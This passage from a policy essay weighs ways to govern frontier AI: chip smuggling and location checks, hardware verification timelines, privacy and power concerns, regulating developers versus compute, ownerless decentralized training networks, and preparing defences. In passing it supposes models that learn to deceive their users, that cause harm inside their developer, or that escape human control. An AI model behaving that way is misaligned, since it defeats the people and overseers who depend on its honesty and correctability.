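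Smuggling creates a similar gap. Liberal.gr reports that tens of thousands of AI chips escape US export controls every year. Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At $40,000 per chip, those transactions would buy at least 20,000 H100s, slightly less than half the number needed for a 60-day run of 10^26 operations. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Location checks seem well suited to this problem. Someone who wants to resell a chip in China needs it to work there, and the checks could show that it had left the country it was sold to.

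Location checks on American exports would not cover chips designed by Huawei and made in a Chinese factory. Tang and Tran's figures imply that China would make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. That is far below American production but many times the number needed for 10^26 FLOP. Both proposed agreements would put Chinese chip factories under inspection. MIRI's coalition would apply export controls to countries that stayed out, then sanctions and possibly stronger action against anyone who still tried to build superintelligence.

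Plan A would also leave consumer hardware outside these controls at first. It treats this hardware as a minor risk at today's production levels, because one frontier training run would take a large share of the world's consumer devices. If production were on course to double, under the plan governments would limit it with tradable permits, or manufacturers would redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI.

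### Readiness and cost

Some of these measures could begin now. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in data centers and installing cameras to make sure that none leave, for which they would only need access to the sites.

Chips that check their own use will take much longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. A chip that securely counts its own operations, for example, would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common. If work began at the end of 2026, these chips would become common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Decentralized networks growing fivefold a year would reach training runs of 10^26 FLOP in about mid-2029,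 so governments would have to rely on records and inspections for the first runs of that size.

The article also warns that the period in which a few companies make nearly all advanced chips may end before the technology is ready, which is a good reason to start soon and to start early in the supply chain. The article recommends that designers aim for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it. This is easier than making tampering impossible, and nuclear inspectors rely on roughly the same approach.

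Plan A expects equipment for monitoring whole data centers to be available within one or two years, and proposes using cruder off switches until then. Equipment that auditors attach to a data center doesn't require a new generation of chips, which explains at least part of the difference from the longer estimate.

Scott Alexander's guess that chips would become a few percent more expensive applies only to Plan A's chip rules. MIRI's agreement would have much larger downsides. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The agreement's limit of 16 H100s would also apply to many universities that have only a few hundred GPUs.

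### Privacy and power

A former adviser to the US government on AI chip export controls argues that strict control of the world's chips could itself lead to catastrophe, because whoever ran such a system would hold enormous power and might use it to make authoritarian rule permanent. The adviser thinks this is especially dangerous when democratic institutions are already weakening.

Supporters of chip controls often point to uranium, which governments have tracked for decades. The adviser considers this a poor comparison. Large quantities of uranium are useful mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the fuel without monitoring anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and an inspector has to learn something about what people compute to identify the dangerous uses. The adviser spent months looking for a technical way to do this without invading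 everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

Alexander replies that Plan A's rules, like those for addictive medicines, would fall mainly on companies. In Astral Codex Ten, he adds that the Trump administration's January 2026 licensing rules already require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, and that hardly anyone objected. Banks already keep records of purchases far more personal than chips. Plan A would improve privacy in one respect, by stopping AI companies from storing consumers' conversations.

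Scher and colleagues answer the worry about power more directly. They concede that governments could abuse their system but expect a worse concentration of power without it, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. They would limit the inspectors' authority to narrow purposes and divide control among several countries. The draft agreement also says inspectors should see only what they need for verification, not military secrets or users' data.

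Alexander's reply is a good answer to the fear that officials will search people's laptops, but the adviser's objection is mainly about who controls the data centers and what inspectors have to know. Alexander himself worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and omit the parts that spread it. Scher and colleagues' safeguards would help only if the most powerful governments respected them.

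The objection is also much stronger against some measures than others. A registry entry or a location check shows who has a chip and roughly where it is, but not what it computes. The adviser accepts some export controls and identity checks on customers, which are fairly similar to registries and location checks. Continuous inspection of everything that runs on the world's AI chips is very different. It is the part of both proposed agreements that no one has yet shown can be verified reliably while protecting privacy.

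## Regulating developers, release and use instead of training compute

Governments could avoid most of that monitoring by regulating the companies that develop AI, the release of their models or the ways people use them. Such rules can apply regardless of where a developer keeps its chips, and some apply regardless of how much compute was used to train a model. If these rules work better than compute rules, the futility argument's fourth premise is false. They are hardest to apply to a decentralized network without an owner, because rules for developers only work if there is a developer to follow them.

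### When pre-training is no longer a good guide

Compute thresholds suited a period when companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training. Caputo (2025) sees increasing evidence that this period is ending. If it is, that would be a serious problem for rules based on large pre-training runs, even if no developer decentralized its training.

California's SB 53 counts the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run, so a company can't get below the threshold just by shifting work from pre-training to later stages. The compute a model uses to answer questions is harder to deal with. Models like o1 do better when they have longer to reason, but a training total doesn't include that extra compute.

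In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who wrote the Hyperdimensional essay, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan list other questions that a compute rule has to settle. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after its release, does all its later use count as training? If a company uses a regulated model to invent a more efficient design, and then trains a new model below the threshold, should the law cover the new model too? Lawmakers could answer all of these, but states might answer them differently, and a model could then be regulated in one state and not in another.

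The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal center develop a definition that is based on dangerous capabilities and could change with the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of this approach because developers would have a good reason not to test their models for dangerous capabilities if finding them led to regulation.

### Rules for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a developer's size to decide whether regulation applies to it. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and lawmakers could count only spending on compute. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

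Distributed training makes no difference to a spending test, because a company that trains a model at 23 sites or rents chips from four cloud providers still pays for all of it. A rule for companies can also address dangers that have little to do with any one model, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or an employee who sabotages the safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve one product at a time, and a drug already on the market doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later.

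A company might try to stay below the limit by dividing its research spending among several subsidiaries. Other areas of law have long dealt with this tactic. Banking regulators look at whether companies are under common control, and courts sometimes hold owners responsible for a company's debts when they use the company to avoid liability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such attempts would be particularly obvious in AI because so few firms are at the frontier.

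California combines the two approaches. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), training compute determines who is a "frontier developer," and a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large ones must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the affiliates could include major investors, but the act defines an affiliate by control, so an ordinary minority stake probably wouldn't count.

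A March 2025 version of a New York bill, on the State Senate website, would have covered developers who had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, including more than $5 million on at least one of them. Legislators have since amended the bill.

A spending threshold and a compute threshold can cover different companies. Heim and Egan put the minimum cost of renting enough chips for 10^26 operations at $350 million. A developer that spent that much on one model and little on anything else could exceed California's compute threshold but would fall far short of Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold.

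By August 2026, three states had passed frontier safety laws, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). These laws demand fairly little. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments. Stricter rules may follow, since Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a plan for a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind all frontier developers with the force of law. The fourth premise therefore looks wrong for large companies. Governments can regulate the developers themselves, and scattered training doesn't weaken that power, though they have so far made only modest use of it.

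### Who answers for a network without an owner

The legal remedies against evasion depend on there being one company to begin with. A court can treat five subsidiaries as a single business, but the contributors to an open network may have no common owner and may never have met.

A spending test would probably miss such a network. If 2,900 peers with eight B200s each shared a run of 10^26 operations worth $350 million, each would supply about $120,000 of computing, roughly one eight-thousandth of the $1 billion limit. A revenue test would probably miss it too, because computing power that people lend to a network isn't revenue, and a network that gives its model away may have no revenue.

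The basic definition in SB 53 is more promising. It covers a "person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model," if that person has used or intends to use enough compute to exceed the threshold. One contributor among thousands has used far too little compute to qualify. Whoever starts a run on other people's machines has arguably initiated it, but a court would have to decide whether that person "uses" the others' compute. The act's definitions don't specify whether a group of strangers can count as one person. The federal bill in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* has similar wording but applies to an "entity," which leaves much the same doubt about whether a loose network counts as one.

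The large decentralized runs so far have had organizers, which gives regulators someone to hold responsible. Pluralis, for example, could remove machines from its network. A regulator could order a company in that position to test the model or stop the run. If the organizer later handed control to the participants, it might still be legally responsible for starting the training, but it might no longer be able to carry out such an order.

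Software developers are easier to find than contributors, but they are often the wrong people to blame. Google researchers published DiLoCo, and it would make little sense to hold them responsible for every model that strangers train with it. It makes more sense to hold a developer responsible if they write and maintain the software for one network and earn tokens from it, because they have influence over what the network does.

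Contributors of hardware have much less influence. The March 2025 New York bill would have counted harm inflicted by another person against a developer only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely." If lawmakers applied that standard to contributors, someone who supplied eight of a network's 23,000 chips would almost certainly escape responsibility. A duty to leave a network once a regulator orders the network to stop would be clearer. Enforcing that duty against thousands of people in several countries would still be slow, and some of those countries might not help.

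A network's design also affects whether its developers could comply with security rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the frameworks it examined require developers to protect a model's parameters against unauthorized access. Every Covenant-72B peer held a complete copy of the model, so at least 70 participants could have kept one. The organizers of a network built that way could hardly promise to keep its parameters secret. Pluralis could come closer to making that promise, because only its own machines held the first and last stages of its model.

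### Hosts, distributors and users

Officials who can't find a developer may still find whoever makes the finished model available. When the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a single order was enough to take both offline, because one company ran them. The order would have worked even if Anthropic had trained them at twenty sites. ARI reports that the Trump administration now regularly prevents the release of frontier models, using criteria it has not specified.

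Sastry and colleagues compare cloud providers to companies that host websites. People who sell illegal drugs online often remain anonymous, and the best a government can do is shut down the servers that host their sites. Similarly, if officials traced a harmful output to a particular model, they could work with the cloud provider running it to shut it down and identify the customer responsible. Sastry and colleagues add that governments would need strict procedures to keep officials from abusing this power. The method would work against a network that rents ordinary cloud servers to offer its model to the public, whoever trained the model. SB 53 doesn't take advantage of this, since its duties on releasing a model fall on the developer, and a company has no duties under the act for merely hosting somebody else's model.

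Once people can download a model, almost anyone with a good server can host it. At 16 bits per parameter, Covenant-72B takes up 144 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two 80-gigabyte H100s. Officials could order the large download sites to remove a model, which would probably stop most casual users from getting it but wouldn't affect existing copies. In Long's proposed network, by contrast, each participant would hold only part of the model, so an order to one of them would remove only a fragment that somebody else might replace.

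Laws on use apply to the user regardless of who trained the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. But broader laws can be very burdensome. Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required businesses to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

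They also doubt that users can deal with dangers that arise in training. Users will seldom be able to detect that a model has learned to deceive people, and they may be the ones it deceives. A law on use can govern how a bank handles loan applications, but it will do little to deter someone planning a mass killing.

### Preparing for capabilities that will spread

Ball recommends that governments build the institutions, laws and skills they will need to keep order as AI advances. In Hyperdimensional he adds that a government that learned to use AI well would be much better at everything else it does. This is sensible, but he doesn't name particular measures.

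Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious people through chip tracking, secure storage of parameters and safeguards in the models. Toner agrees about the danger but disagrees with trying to prevent the spread of such models indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing any given capability falls so quickly. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

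Toner instead proposes making good use of what she calls the "adaptation buffer," which is much like Pilz and colleagues' "critical period." Governments could help power and water companies improve their computer security, add the newest models' abilities to widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery after a major attack. They could also prepare for biological weapons by storing protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner says she is not an expert in either field and means these only as examples.

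None of this requires officials to know who trained a model. They can find utilities, hospitals and laboratories and the people who run them, and these institutions' defenses help whether an attacker got a model from a company, a thief or a network that no one owns. The fourth premise is therefore weakest where the danger is a particular kind of attack that people can prepare for.

But preparation takes time, and the buffer may be short. Toner writes that a capability that first needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun. If it lasts two years from the date of her essay, it will end in 2027. She favors limited delays in openly releasing new capabilities, and better forecasting, such as trials that measure how much a model helps people make a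 biological weapon.

She also acknowledges that the plan could fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, for which it has no comparable experience.

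The sceptics' essay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* goes further. It argues that attempts to stop AI's spread are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defenses across society. This is a fair criticism of relying on chip controls alone. But distributed defenses have to work in thousands of places, and an attacker can look for a hospital or water company that has not adopted them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) seems closer to the truth in describing adaptation as a "crucial complement" to measures that change what AI can do.

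### When someone refuses to comply

The reader who objected to Ball's essay wanted many of the things Toner recommends, including heavy investment in cybersecurity before dangerous models become widespread. But the reader thought most plans for governing AI amount to asking somebody to do something and hoping they will. The reader therefore wanted governments to be able to shut down a data center, a milder sanction than jailing the staff.

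A government can also fine a domestic company or take it to court. Under current law, a fine may be too small to deter a large frontier developer, since SB 53's maximum penalty is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. Lawmakers could raise the penalty, but a company that expected to gain billions might still pay it and keep breaking the rule. Control of chips is then a useful last resort, even if the rule is unrelated to training compute.

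Sastry and colleagues expect every system for regulating frontier AI to include rules on deployment, but they argue that such rules would come too late to prevent the worst harms. Officials can't reliably find every copy of a published or stolen model. Watching only the largest or most sensitive uses wouldn't solve this, because one private user could design a pathogen and share the design with many others. A model might even do serious damage inside the company that built it, before its release. Sastry and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts some ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

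These are good reasons to keep compute rules for developers with large data centers. Those rules help much less against an ownerless network, because it has no central data center to switch off. A government would have to act against the contributors one by one, or use controls on chip sales and ownership that it had already set up.

### Where the two sides agree

Sceptics of compute rules accept more of them than their essays' titles suggest. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating a whole company once it has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP could be a sensible intermediate step. California's approach is close to this. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone with eight GPUs in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit how many developers can build the largest clusters. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and use compute controls only where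 the risk justifies acting before any harm occurs. All of them want governments to understand what the leading developers are doing.

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same possibility and admit, "we do not have any very good answer." They write that strict limits on who may possess or use such models might become necessary, but that these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. The only measure they endorse without much hesitation is a massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

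Toner and MIRI still disagree about whether governments should accept that dangerous capabilities will spread. Toner would delay the spread for a while and use the time to prepare. MIRI expects that no one will be able to defend against superintelligence, so it would rather stop the research that makes dangerous capabilities cheaper.
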